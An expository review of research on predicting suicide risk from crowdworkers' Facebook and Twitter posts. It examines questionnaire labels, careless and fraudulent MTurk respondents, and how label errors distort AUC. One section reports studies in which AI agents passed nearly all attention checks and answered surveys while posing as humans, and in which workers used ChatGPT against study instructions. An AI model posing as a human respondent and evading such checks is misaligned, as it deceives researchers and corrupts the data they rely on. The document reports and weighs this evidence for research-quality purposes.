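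The comparison isn't fair. Those 365 studies measured people at one time and recorded their suicidal thoughts or behaviour later, with the average study lasting nearly ten years. Ophir and colleagues' model only had to detect a present state, which is much easier. The older studies also seldom combined risk factors, so the benchmark largely reflects how well single factors predict, while the model used everything a person had written. Badian and colleagues repeat the comparison.

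The depression questionnaire in Ophir and colleagues' survey provides a fairer benchmark for detection. Its scores correlated with scores on the Columbia scale at 0.44, which corresponds roughly to an AUC of 0.75. Its nine questions could therefore probably rank the participants about as well as the best model did with a year of posts. The model could still be useful because it is meant to find people whom nobody has questioned, but this result is far from showing that it outperforms fifty years of suicide research.

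Machine-learning models that forecast later self-harm and death are the closer comparison for prediction. Spittal and colleagues found that these models do no better than traditional risk scales and classify as low risk more than half of the people who later go to hospital for self-harm or die by suicide. None of the three crowdworker studies tested its model on later events, so it is unknown whether the crowdworker models would do better.

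### Other questionnaires from the same sitting

The multi-task model's advantage came from training on the other questionnaires, which participants had filled in during the same few minutes as the Columbia scale. The test was still fair, because the model was given none of the test group's answers. The design also makes sense because depression and loneliness are known to accompany suicidal thoughts, so training on measures of them could help a model that has only 701 people to train on.

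Answers given in one sitting can correlate for reasons other than the conditions they measure. Someone in a bad mood may score higher on everything, as may someone who habitually picks strong answers or isn't reading carefully. A model that learns to recognise such people from their posts will also do better at predicting the suicide label, and testing can't reveal this because the test labels come from the same kind of sitting. The questionnaires also overlap in content. The ninth question on the depression questionnaire is about thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm, so one of the risk factors partly measures the outcome.

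Ophir and colleagues treat the correlation between the scales as evidence that the suicide answers are valid. But in *The Turker Blues*, Ophir, Sisso and colleagues warn that fake and inattentive respondents can inflate such correlations. They removed the respondents they could identify, which helps, but agreement between a person's answers still can't show that they are true. A second measurement on another day, or by another method, would be much more convincing.

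Lissak and colleagues' study of boredom has the same limitation. They used software to sort the Facebook posts into topics, four of which were associated with Columbia scores, boredom most strongly. Together the four accounted for only 3.7% of the variation in scores. The researchers then gave 1,062 new people questionnaires on boredom, depression and suicide. Boredom was again associated with higher suicide scores, but the association was indirect, through depression, with no significant direct effect. Although the paper's title refers to suicide behavior, 64% of the Facebook users had scored zero on the Columbia scale and another 23% had scored one or two, which correspond to its questions about suicidal thoughts. Only 0.8%, about eight people, had the top score of six.

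### Who remained in the samples

Women made up 77% of Ophir and colleagues' final sample and 83% of Badian and colleagues'. The requirement to post often may have excluded more men than women.

In *The Turker Blues*, Ophir, Sisso and colleagues seem to describe the same recruits as the Facebook study. In both, every worker needed a Facebook account and exactly 236 had suspicious addresses. The paper reports that 36% of its 2,719 recruits were female, but this is probably a misprint for the share of men. If 36% were women, the filters kept about 79% of the women and 13% of the men, and women made up only about an eighth of the people removed. That is hard to believe, given that many recruits failed the quality checks and many more posted too little. If 36% were men, the filters kept about 44% of the women and 24% of the men, and the share of women rose from 64% to 77%.

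The filters probably raised the share of women in the sample, though the attention checks may have contributed as well as the minimum number of posts. The higher share in the image study suggests that asking for many images raised it further.

About 19 of Badian and colleagues' 92 high-risk participants were men, which works out to four or five in each test group. That is too few to judge whether the model works for men, who die by suicide at higher rates than women.

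People in the final samples also reported far more suicide risk than the general population, and MTurk workers report more distress than other people even after researchers remove careless respondents. The samples exclude users who rarely post, and Lissak and colleagues point out that some of them may be depressed.

### The case for asking people directly

Badian and colleagues make the fullest argument for labeling people by questionnaire rather than by reading their posts. They object that labels based on posts are circular and miss people who keep silent online. They also point out that readers can't tell whether a suicidal post is sincere, so some positive labels will be false.

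Their argument is sound, and results across the field fit it. In García-Martínez and colleagues' review, models with questionnaire labels tend to score lower. One model, from a study of 142 Instagram users in Hawaii, 33 of whom reported current suicidal ideation, had an AUC of 0.76. Another, from a study of 975 female users, had an AUC of 0.74, but its label combined ideation with attempts, so it is unclear which of the two the model detected. By contrast, two models built on existing collections of labelled posts and users reached 0.944 and 0.995. Differences in sample size and in the proportion of cases explain some of the gap. Part of it probably also arises because suicidal language is much easier to recognise than a suicidal person who is writing about something else.

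A lower AUC can therefore be a more valuable result if it was measured against a better label. Reviewers do not always give studies credit for using better labels. García-Martínez and colleagues rated none of the 18 studies as having a low overall risk of bias, but they rated the outcome as low risk in 14, including some whose labels came from people reading posts. Label quality seems to have made little difference to the ratings.

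Questionnaire labels are still uncommon. *Mental Health Risk Detection From Social Media Text Data*, a review of 136 studies, found that researchers most often take their labels from the platform or community where people post, and that checks against clinical information are limited.

### The 2024 validation of a Twitter model

Kaminsky and colleagues' *Machine Learning–Based Suicide Risk Prediction Model for Suicidal Trajectory on Social Media* (2024) tests an algorithm called SAIPH against people's own answers. SAIPH converts tweets into scores for things like loneliness, stress and hopelessness, then combines these into a single risk score. The team had originally trained it to separate people who mentioned their suicidal thoughts on Twitter from people who didn't. On new Twitter users with the same kind of label, it had an AUC of 0.87.

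The researchers used two Canadian surveys for validation. One covered 159 students at Carleton University in Ottawa, who received course credit, and the other covered 307 people who had answered a public survey about the COVID-19 pandemic. Neither group came from MTurk. The label was each person's answer to one question from a depression questionnaire, which asked about the past week and was scored from 0 to 3. No clinician interviewed anyone for the label, and the study did not use medical records.

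The two surveys asked different questions, so the same score meant different things. In the student survey, a 3 meant the person would end their life if they could. In the pandemic survey, a 3 could mean detailed thoughts several times a day, a specific plan or an attempt, which are three of the outcomes that researchers most need to distinguish. A 1 in that survey meant feeling that life was empty or wondering whether it was worth living, which isn't necessarily suicidal ideation.

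SAIPH scores were related to the answers in both groups, but the relationship depended on how much people tweeted and how many days of tweets the researchers included. The association was significant in both groups with 12 to 16 days of tweets, but not in the pandemic group with two to eleven days. The researchers tried many time windows without correcting for the number of tests, as they acknowledge, so the best windows probably look better than they are. García-Martínez and colleagues quote AUCs of 0.71 to 0.87 from this validation, but Kaminsky and colleagues themselves urge caution about the AUCs because few participants had high scores and some of those had tweeted little just before the survey.

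Some people in the pandemic survey answered several times. Over periods of up to two weeks, changes in their SAIPH scores correlated weakly (0.27) with changes in their reported suicidal thoughts, and only 35 of the 109 people followed had reported any change in those thoughts. But tracking changes within a person is a harder test than telling people apart at a single moment, and none of the MTurk studies attempted it.

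### The authors' call for clinical validation

The MTurk researchers often describe their labels as "clinically valid" or "validated", but those words properly apply to the questionnaire. Lissak and colleagues say they consulted the Columbia scale's principal developer before choosing its electronic screening version, and they cite research in which that version performed about as well as an interview by a clinician. They chose the instrument carefully, but that doesn't show that 1,006 anonymous workers answered it accurately, and no one checked any of their answers with a clinician.

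In their limitations section, Ophir and colleagues accept that self-report may be less accurate than a face-to-face structured interview or a formal medical assessment, and note that they had no data on deaths. They recommend that later studies add other external criteria. Badian and colleagues write in theirs that their ground truth may contain biases and inaccuracies because it relies entirely on what crowdworkers reported from a distance, "with no personal communication". They ask for structured clinical interviews, preferably by trained physicians or psychologists, and for medical records of suicide attempts and data on deaths. They also want tests on clinical populations, perhaps including hospital patients, with and without confirmed suicidal intentions.

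These requests would address different weaknesses. An interview soon after the questionnaire could show whether participants understood the questions and meant their answers, which would test how well the models detect a present state. Records of later attempts and deaths would test whether the models can also predict them, and a model could pass one test and fail the other. Interviews are more practical to start with in samples of this size. Researchers could interview all 92 high-risk participants in the image study and a similar number of the rest, whereas hardly any of the 841 participants would be likely to die by suicide within a few years.

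## Careless, fraudulent and unrepresentative respondents in online samples

Researchers can confirm a questionnaire answer by interview only if they can find the person who gave it and that person was paying attention. Neither is certain on crowdsourcing platforms. Careless respondents answer without properly reading the questions. Fraudulent ones lie about who or where they are, usually to get paid. Honest, attentive respondents can still differ from the public, for instance by being younger or more depressed.

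Careless responding is common in online samples. *On assessing trait rumination using the Ruminative Response Scale* cites a pooled estimate of about 11.7% from 48 crowdsourced studies of alcohol use. Researchers try to detect careless or false answers with attention checks, which can be survey items or statistics.

### Depression rates in *The Turker Blues*

In *The Turker Blues*, Ophir and colleagues measured how these respondents affect mental health data. They gave MTurk workers the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about nine symptoms of depression in the past two weeks, each scored from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). Workers who scored 2 or 3 on at least five symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest, screened positive for major depression, though a positive screen is not a diagnosis.

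The first study ran from May to July 2018 and appears to have recruited the participants for the Facebook models. It had eight attention checks. Two were questions with only one sensible answer, two flagged anyone who seemed to read faster than ten words a second, three flagged long runs of identical answers, and one compared each person's pattern of answers with everyone else's. A separate tool flagged IP addresses that were outside the United States or showed signs of automated or fake accounts. The second study, in October 2018, used six checks and no longer required participants to have a Facebook account.

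| Group | Workers, study 1 | Major depression, study 1 | Workers, study 2 | Major depression, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed no checks | 1,848 | 12.9% | 1,461 | 11.0% |
| Failed one check | 427 | 26.0% | 161 | 26.1% |
| Failed two or more | 181 | 31.5% | 118 | 55.1% |
| Suspicious address | 236 | 38.6% | 614 | 61.9% |
| Everyone | 2,692 | 18.5% | 2,354 | 27.5% |

Workers who failed a check or had a suspicious address made up 31% of the first study's sample but about 52% of its apparent cases of depression. In the second study, they made up 38% of the sample and about 75% of the apparent cases. The share of suspicious addresses tripled in the few months between the studies, so the Facebook researchers probably recruited before the problem was at its worst.

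Some workers may have failed checks because they were depressed, since poor concentration is a symptom of depression. The second study allows a partial test of this because it included a question about psychiatric medication. Among attentive workers, 18.5% reported taking some, compared with 14.9% of those who failed one check and 24.6% of those who failed more, but the differences were not significant. Workers who failed one check had more than twice the depression rate of attentive workers but were no more likely to report taking medication, which fits careless answering better than real illness. The group that failed two or more checks had only 118 people, and some of them could well have been ill.

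### How random answers inflate rare conditions

Someone who answers a yes/no question at random says "yes" half the time. Such answers barely change the measured rate of something that half the population has, but they can greatly inflate the measured rate of something rare.

If 5% of respondents answer a yes-or-no question at random, the measured rate will be 95% of the true rate plus 2.5 percentage points. If the true rates match the national survey's figures for adults, the measured rate would be 7.5% instead of 5.3% for serious thoughts of suicide, and 3.4% instead of 0.9% for attempts. About three quarters of the reported attempts would come from people who answered at random.

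A scale with several questions can be even more vulnerable, because a random answerer has more chances to qualify. In the image study by Badian and colleagues, a "yes" to any of the last four Columbia questions was enough for a high-risk label, and someone who tossed a coin for every answer would have received that label 70% of the time. If 20 such people had passed the checks and entered the final sample of 841, they would account for about 14 of the 92 high-risk labels.

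Purely random answers to the PHQ-9 would meet the study's criterion for major depression about 44% of the time. In the first study, 38.6% of workers with suspicious addresses met it, which is close to that rate. In the second study, 61.9% did, which is too high for chance, so many of those workers must have favoured the higher answers.

Random answers can also make a questionnaire look more reliable. The usual measure of reliability, Cronbach's alpha, is high when people who score high on one question also score high on the others. In a hypothetical sample of 100 people without suicidal thoughts, 95 correctly answer "no" to six questions about such thoughts, and the other five toss a coin for each. Anyone who says "yes" to one question must be a coin-tosser, so they have a 50% chance of saying "yes" to the next, compared with 2.5% for the whole sample. The questions would correlate at about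 0.49 and alpha would be about 0.85, which researchers usually call good, even though every "yes" is false.

### Honest respondents who differ from the public

Even after screening, the workers in the second study were three times as likely to meet the criterion for major depression as people in a national survey that used the same questionnaire (11% against 3.6%). Carelessness is unlikely to explain this, because about 18% of the screened workers would have to have answered at random without being caught to produce the whole gap. Ophir and colleagues also found 108 workers who had taken part in both studies and passed every check in each. Their depression scores four months apart correlated at 0.79, which would not happen if many of them had answered at random.

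The researchers then looked at how the two samples differed in sex, age, income, education, work, health, weight, exercise, sleep and time spent sitting. Together these differences explained 42.7% of the gap in depression. Exercise, sleep and sitting accounted for most of that, while the demographic differences accounted for about 4% of the gap. MTurk workers were younger, which would raise their rate of depression, but also better educated, which would lower it.

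Even the 42.7% is hard to interpret. Trouble sleeping is one of the nine symptoms on the questionnaire, and depressed people often become less active, so adjusting for sleep and exercise partly adjusts for depression itself. The figure is the share of the gap that these measures can account for statistically, which may not be the share they cause.

Ophir and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the rest of the difference between the MTurk and national depression rates. MTurk may attract people who are already depressed or socially anxious, or long hours of solitary online work may make people depressed. The workers' answers may also be more accurate than those in the national survey, which sent interviewers to people's homes. Stigma may have kept some people from admitting symptoms to an interviewer, and the company may have briefly lifted their mood. If so, the national figure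 is too low and the MTurk figure may be about right.

The answers about medication suggest that at least part of the difference is real. Among attentive workers, 15.5% reported taking antidepressants or mood stabilisers, compared with 7.1% in the national survey. People may be reluctant to tell an interviewer about medication too, but whether they take it is a more concrete question than how often they have felt hopeless.

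In the Facebook study by Ophir and colleagues, 36% of participants reported at least a wish to be dead. The same uncertainty applies to this figure, so it can't be used to estimate the rate among the public.

### False identities

*The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis* traces the 2018 fall in the quality of MTurk data to people abroad who hid their location to take surveys meant for Americans. Many of them gave nonsensical or random answers. At the time, many researchers suspected bots, which are programs that fill in surveys automatically.

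Leib Litman, a cofounder of the recruitment company CloudResearch, later studied such accounts with colleagues. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes the results. The team showed respondents pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as eggplant, which is called brinjal in India. Among respondents with a history of poor data, 96% gave the Indian names. When the team invited respondents who looked like bots to video interviews, they met real people, many of whom spoke little English. The researchers also found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold MTurk worker identities.

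These respondents said "yes" more often than "no", perhaps because a "yes" often qualifies people for more studies. The same habit could explain why workers with suspicious addresses in *The Turker Blues* had higher depression rates than chance would produce. Litman's company has a commercial interest in the problem, but video interviews are strong evidence that these respondents were human.

False identities are especially damaging if researchers later want to check answers against medical or death records. They can't link a participant who gave a false name or lives in another country to those records, and a bought account may lead them to the wrong person's records.

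### Dishonest and mischievous answers about suicide

Schuler, Baer and colleagues (2022) discarded over half of the data they collected for *A Psychometric Pilot Study Examining the Functions of Suicidal Communications* because its quality was low. To study why people tell others about their suicidal thoughts, they recruited MTurk workers with approval ratings of at least 95%. They used a test to block bots, removed duplicate respondents and included several attention checks, but still warn that they may have missed some poor responses.

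The payment rules may have added to the risk of false answers. Workers received $1 for a survey of 30 to 45 minutes, but only if they passed the attention checks and reported either suicidal ideation in the past year or exposure to someone else's suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Anyone who worked out the rule had a reason to claim one or the other. Of those kept in the sample, 26.4% reported at least one hospitalisation for a suicide attempt. The figure could be accurate for a group selected for having talked about suicide, but Schuler and colleagues could not check it because the survey was anonymous.

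This incentive is less of a concern in the Facebook studies. The workers in *The Turker Blues* were paid for finishing the survey, so they had nothing obvious to gain by claiming suicidal thoughts.

Some people give false answers for amusement rather than money. These mischievous respondents often choose rare or shocking answers, which are common options in a suicide questionnaire. They can pass attention checks because they have read the questions. If one person in 100 falsely claimed a suicide attempt as a joke, a true rate of 0.9% would appear as about 1.9%. Litman recommends asking about impossible things, such as eating at a fictional restaurant, which can catch people who say "yes" to everything but could miss those who choose their false answers more selectively.

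### AI respondents

Software can now answer surveys carefully. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (November 2025), Westwood reported that an AI agent he had built passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. The agent also gave broadly coherent answers to personality questionnaires, so consistency checks would not reliably expose it. The Twitter and Facebook recruits answered their questionnaires years before such agents existed, but anyone collecting a similar dataset today has to consider that some responses may come from them.

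Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that he overstated the threat. They say he showed that an agent can complete a survey it is given, which is much easier than maintaining an account on a platform that tracks its members over time. They also object that nobody can reproduce his results because he withheld his code. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected their reply in May 2026. Andrew Gordon, one of the five authors, works for the recruitment platform Prolific, which Rothschild used to advise.

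Gordon also led *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study that tried to measure how many survey respondents are AI agents. He and his colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms. They detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses on MTurk and in at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged responses were of poor quality and looked more like the work of older bots than of modern AI. Differences in quality between human respondents on different platforms mattered several times more than agents did.

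Prolific built the detection tool and funded the study that tested it. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outside researchers test the tool. His objection is fair, as is the complaint about his own missing code. The study also covered only five AI systems, one of them Prolific's own, so it doesn't measure how well the tool would catch an agent designed to evade it.

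Other researchers have found higher rates. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave respondents tests that AI agents tend to fail. Failure rates ranged from 6% to 41% across seven platforms, compared with 2.4% among people tested in person. Some of those who failed online may have been human, since a bored worker at home may make more mistakes than a volunteer under observation. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found that people had used AI to help with under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on MTurk, though their surveys had only 250 participants in total. None of the participants used an agent that operates a web browser.

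The largest study, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), matched 408 Prolific workers' ChatGPT histories to the studies they had taken between December 2022 and February 2026. The workers all used ChatGPT at least weekly and had agreed to share their data. Of their 712,930 submissions, 1% involved help from ChatGPT, and the rate did not rise over time. However, 68% of the workers had used it for at least one submission. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues declare no competing interests.

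| Study | What it counted | MTurk | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues | Automated agents | 11–16% | 1% or less |
| Zhang and colleagues | Respondents failing AI tests | 40% | 6% |
| Xu and Malkin | AI-assisted responses | Over 80% | Under 10% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions with help from ChatGPT | Not studied | 1% |

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies counted different things. All three studies that covered both platforms found far more problems on MTurk, where the Twitter and Facebook researchers recruited. The 1% figure is the most direct measurement, but it may be too low because Sehgal and colleagues saw only ChatGPT histories, and about three quarters of the workers also used other AI services more than once a month. It may also be too high for Prolific as a whole, since everyone in the sample used ChatGPT regularly.

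About 55% of the AI-assisted submissions included help with subjective or personal answers, and about half included help with multiple-choice questions, ratings or other short fixed answers. But an honest worker has little reason to consult a chatbot about a few yes/no questions on suicidal thoughts, so the rate of assistance for such a questionnaire may well be lower than average.

Fully automated respondents would have a different effect from random ones. Westwood's agent refused to endorse two items on a questionnaire about wanting to see chaos, probably because its underlying model had been trained to avoid undesirable statements. If agents treat suicide questions the same way, they will deny suicidal thoughts and make the measured rate too low. Researchers would then not see the implausibly high rates that exposed the bad data in *The Turker Blues*.

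Today's low rates may not last as agents become cheaper to run. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (September 2026) argues that agents have been rare partly because running them cost too much compared with what surveys pay.

### What screening can and cannot fix

Screening works well against careless answers and crude fraud. In the second study of *The Turker Blues*, it cut the apparent rate of major depression from 27.5% to 11%. But researchers need several kinds of check, because almost a fifth of the workers with suspicious addresses in that study passed every attention check and only the address tool detected them.

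Good study design also prevents some bad data. Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The burden for high quality online data collection lies with researchers*, argue that researchers are responsible for data quality, whichever platform they use. They were responding to a paper that concluded that fewer than 3% of its MTurk responses came from humans. Sulik told the Association for Psychological Science that the paper used raw data from a long, boring and poorly paid survey, and that 5% to 10% junk data is normal. Even 5% is enough to distort the rate of something as rare as a suicide attempt, so suicide researchers can't simply accept it.

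A platform could partly overcome the limits of checks within a single survey by tracking workers across studies. Sehgal and colleagues found that 5% of workers produced 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. If the platform could have identified and removed these workers in advance, the rate of AI-assisted submissions would have fallen from 1% to 0.4%. Workers currently risk little, as shown by the submissions in which they used ChatGPT against a study's explicit instructions. All 60 of those with a payment decision were approved and paid.

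Stricter screening may also remove some people whose depression makes it hard to concentrate, and who may be at higher risk of suicide. Honest people can also give inconsistent answers. Mars, Cornish and colleagues (2016), in *Using Data Linkage to Investigate Inconsistent Reporting of Self-Harm and Questionnaire Non-Response*, found that a third of participants in a British cohort reported self-harm inconsistently over time. Those participants were less likely to have depression, and fewer had harmed themselves with suicidal intent. Some may have forgotten an episode or come to see it differently. Deleting all of them would remove honest people and leave a sample of more severe cases.

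Attention checks can't make a sample representative. Researchers can give more weight to underrepresented groups, but only for characteristics they have measured. Such characteristics explained less than half of the difference in depression between MTurk workers and the public. Weighting also can't replace people who never join these platforms.

Honest, attentive respondents can still answer wrongly because they understand the question differently from the researcher. In *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, 10.7% of those who said they had attempted suicide had not made an attempt by the researchers' definition. This became clear only when coders read their descriptions of what had happened.

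## How wrong labels change a model and its measured accuracy

Researchers use labels both to train a model and to test it, so wrong labels can make the model worse, its measured accuracy misleading, or both. They can make a good model look poor or a useless one look good, depending more on which people are mislabelled than on how many.

### A questionnaire given to 10,000 people

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 people are truly at risk, and that researchers label everyone with a questionnaire that has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

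| | Truly at risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled positive | 400 | 475 | 875 |
| Labelled negative | 100 | 9,025 | 9,125 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Fewer than 6% of the labels are wrong, but most of the errors are among the 875 people labelled positive, of whom only 400 (46%) are true cases. People who are not at risk outnumber those who are by 19 to one, so mislabelling even 5% of them produces 475 false positives, more than the 400 true cases the questionnaire finds.

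The observed prevalence, meaning the share of people labelled positive, adds up the cases that the questionnaire catches and the non-cases that it wrongly includes:

observed prevalence = sensitivity × true prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true prevalence)

Here that is 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0875, or 8.75% instead of 5%. A researcher who knows the sensitivity and specificity can run the calculation backwards:

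true prevalence = (observed prevalence + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives the correct 5%, but a small error in the assumed specificity changes the result a lot. An assumed specificity of 0.92 would give 1.0%, and 0.97 would give 7.5%.

### Random errors

Label errors are random here if they are unrelated to the model's inputs among people with the same true status. In that case, the 100 at-risk people the questionnaire misses write the same kinds of posts as the 400 it finds, and the 475 people it wrongly flags write like everyone else who is not at risk.

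A model may have a true AUC of 0.80, but its measured AUC comes from comparing labelled positives with labelled negatives, and in most of those pairs at least one label is wrong.

| Labelled positive is really | Labelled negative is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the labelled positive scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A case | A non-case | 45.2% | 0.80 |
| A non-case | A non-case | 53.7% | 0.50 |
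| A case | A case | 0.5% | 0.50 |
| A non-case | A case | 0.6% | 0.20 |

The weighted average is 0.63. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved the general rule. If a is the share of labelled positives who are really non-cases, and b is the share of labelled negatives who are really cases, then

measured AUC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUC − 0.5)

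In the example, a is 0.543 and b is 0.011, so the measured AUC keeps only about 45% of the model's lead over guessing. Even a perfect model would score just 0.72, the same AUC as the Facebook image model by Badian and colleagues. A mediocre model with good labels or an excellent one with bad labels could produce that score, and the AUC alone isn't enough to tell which, though it would be far-fetched to conclude that their model is perfect.

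False positives cause nearly all of the drop in measured AUC here, because a is about fifty times as large as b. A stricter questionnaire, with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.99, would miss twice as many people at risk, but the same model's measured AUC would rise from 0.63 to 0.72.

The measured AUC also depends on how common the outcome is. In a clinic where 20% of people are at risk, the same model and the original questionnaire would give a measured AUC of 0.725, although neither had improved. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, makes the same point about sensitivity and specificity. These are independent of prevalence only if the reference labels are perfect, though researchers often treat them as independent anyway. Comparing AUCs from a general sample and a clinical one is therefore risky even when both studies used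 the same questionnaire.

### What random errors do to training

Random label errors do less harm to training than to measurement. Because the formula is a straight line that slopes upwards, a model with a higher true AUC also has a higher expected AUC on the wrong labels. Menon and colleagues conclude that developers can train a model to rank people well without knowing the label error rates. The same holds for balanced error, which is the average of the model's error rates among cases and non-cases. Training for ordinary accuracy generally requires some knowledge of the label error rates, as *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) also explains. An exception is when cases and non-cases are equally likely to be mislabelled. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, shows that a better model then still makes fewer apparent errors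 on average, provided that fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

In the example, wrong labels shrink the measured gap between any two models to 45% of its true size. Random variation falls only with the square root of the sample size, so researchers would need roughly five times as many people to tell the models apart.

Ranking people correctly is also easier than giving each person the right probability. In the example, a model that fits the labels perfectly would estimate each person's chance of being labelled positive, which is 5% plus three quarters of their true risk. Someone with a true risk of 1% would get an estimate of 5.75%. Checking the estimates against the same questionnaire would not reveal this error. The error matters for Seyedsalehi and Fazel's case for suicide models, which depends on giving each person an accurate probability.

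### Errors that follow the inputs

The 475 false positives might share a trait that the model can detect. Perhaps they bought their accounts and post very little, or they exaggerate everything they write. A model that ranked these 475 people first and everyone else at random would be useless for predicting suicide. Measured against the labels, its AUC would be 0.77, because it would rank 475 of the 875 labelled positives above every labelled negative and the other 400 above half of them on average. Measured against the truth, its AUC would be 0.475, slightly worse than chance, because it would rank 475 people who are not at risk above everyone who is.

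The same questionnaire can therefore make models look better or worse than they are.

| Model | AUC against the labels | AUC against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Good model, random label errors | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Perfect detector of true risk | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Perfect copy of the questionnaire | 1.00 | 0.875 |
| Ranks the 475 false positives first | 0.77 | 0.475 |

A researcher who chose between these models by their measured AUC would prefer the worthless one to the perfect detector.

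Few real models would be as bad as the last one in the table, but a real model could plausibly copy some of the mistakes in its labels. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of software that looks for infected tooth roots on X-rays, examines a similar problem. In most of the studies it identified, the label was a dentist's reading of the same image. By one estimate, such readings find only 27% of the disease that laboratory examination of the tissue finds. If a model agreed with 90% of the dentists' positive readings and otherwise behaved as they did, it would detect about 26% of the disease, but its reported sensitivity would be 90%.

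Less extreme shared mistakes can also inflate measured accuracy. In an example from *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, a test that detects 80% of cases appears to detect 96%, because it tends to miss the same patients as the reference test. Foody shows by simulation that shared mistakes can give a good score to a classifier no better than a coin toss, even on a measure that supporters recommend because a high score is supposed to require good results for both cases and non-cases.

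Training suffers too. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, found that when errors depend on the inputs, a model trained to rank people by their labels may rank them wrongly by their true risk. Consider two people who would each be labelled positive 80% of the time if they were at risk:

- Anna has a true risk of 10% and belongs to a group that answers carefully, with a 2% false positive rate. Her chance of a positive label is 9.8%.
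- Ben has a true risk of 2% and belongs to a group that answers carelessly, with a 30% false positive rate. His chance of a positive label is 31%.

A model that fits the labels perfectly will put Ben well above Anna.

Label errors don't change how people rank by risk if the errors are most common among borderline people and become rarer as a person's true status becomes clearer, and if the difference between the two error rates also meets a certain condition. Some questionnaire errors probably follow this pattern, since people with vague or passing thoughts may struggle to choose between "yes" and "no". Careless answers don't, because even someone who is clearly not at risk can tick boxes at random.

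Menon and colleagues also prove that wrong labels don't change the most accurate yes/no classifier if people with the same inputs are equally likely to be mislabeled whether or not they are at risk, and if that chance is always below one half. This result is of limited use in suicide research because the most accurate classifier flags only people whose risk exceeds 50%, which for a rare outcome may be almost nobody.

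### Why a larger sample does not fix the measurement

A larger test sample reduces random sampling error but doesn't correct the labels. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for the good model's AUC would run from about 0.61 to 0.65 with 10,000 people, and from 0.632 to 0.636 with a million. The true value is 0.80, so the larger sample only makes the researchers more certain of a wrong answer. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) derives the same result for tests of language models, where random label errors bias the AUC however many examples there are.

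More training data helps a model overcome random errors, but it can make matters worse if the errors depend on the inputs. A model trained on 10,000 people might only partly recognise the careless group that Ben belongs to, while a model trained on a million could learn to identify it precisely. Combining data from several sites does not solve this if every site labels people the same way. The dental review points out that ten institutions with the same flawed labelling method would produce a larger but still invalid dataset.

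### Accurate labels for the wrong outcome

A questionnaire can record suicidal thoughts accurately and still be a poor source of labels for a model that predicts suicide attempts. This is target mismatch, which differs from label error because it can occur even when everyone answers truthfully.

Suicidal thoughts often occur without a suicide attempt. *Classifying Suicide Attempts from Suicidal Ideation among Adolescents using Machine Learning* (Hong and Yang, 2025) used Korean survey data to separate adolescents who had attempted suicide from those who had only thought about it. Of the 69,840 adolescents analyzed, 19.0% had made an attempt.

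If the 500 people at risk in the invented example are those with suicidal thoughts, that share means that 95 of them (19%) have attempted suicide. Suppose that nobody else has, and that the labels now identify all 500 correctly. A model that copied the labels perfectly would have an AUC of 0.98 for attempts, because it would rank the 95 above almost everyone who had not attempted suicide. But it would give all 500 people the same score, so it would not help a clinic that already knew who had suicidal thoughts and wanted to know which of them were most likely to have attempted suicide.

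A broader label makes the mismatch worse. Ophir and colleagues' "general risk" label, for example, includes people who reported only a passive wish to be dead. Asking about passive thoughts more carefully, or having a clinician ask, would make the label more accurate, but it still wouldn't identify who attempts suicide, which a model of attempts needs.

The AUC formula for random errors can't correct for the 405 "false positives" that arise in the example when reported thoughts are used as a label for attempts, because those errors aren't random. The 405 are people with suicidal thoughts, and they probably write and answer questions much more like the 95 than like the general public.

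### Inputs and labels from the same answers

Label errors are especially likely to correlate with the inputs when the labels and inputs come from the same questionnaire, because a respondent's habit, such as always picking the strongest option, affects both. Psychologists call this shared-method bias.

In *Predicting suicide attempts among Norwegian adolescents without using suicide-related items*, Haghish, Czajkowski and von Soest (2023) removed the most obvious overlap between the predictors and the label. They trained a model on 173,664 adolescents' answers to 169 survey questions, none of which asked about suicidal thoughts, plans or earlier attempts. This makes the model more practical, since it can be hard to ask a whole population of teenagers about suicide. It also prevents the model from basing its predictions on questions closely related to the label.

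A teenager who claims a suicide attempt as a joke may also claim heavy drug use in the same survey. The model could then learn to associate that pattern of joke answers with a positive label, and it would score well on the held-out teenagers because some of them joke in the same way. This model would be a milder version of the one that ranked the 475 false positives first. A larger sample would not prevent this, and measured accuracy could even fall if the researchers removed the jokers.

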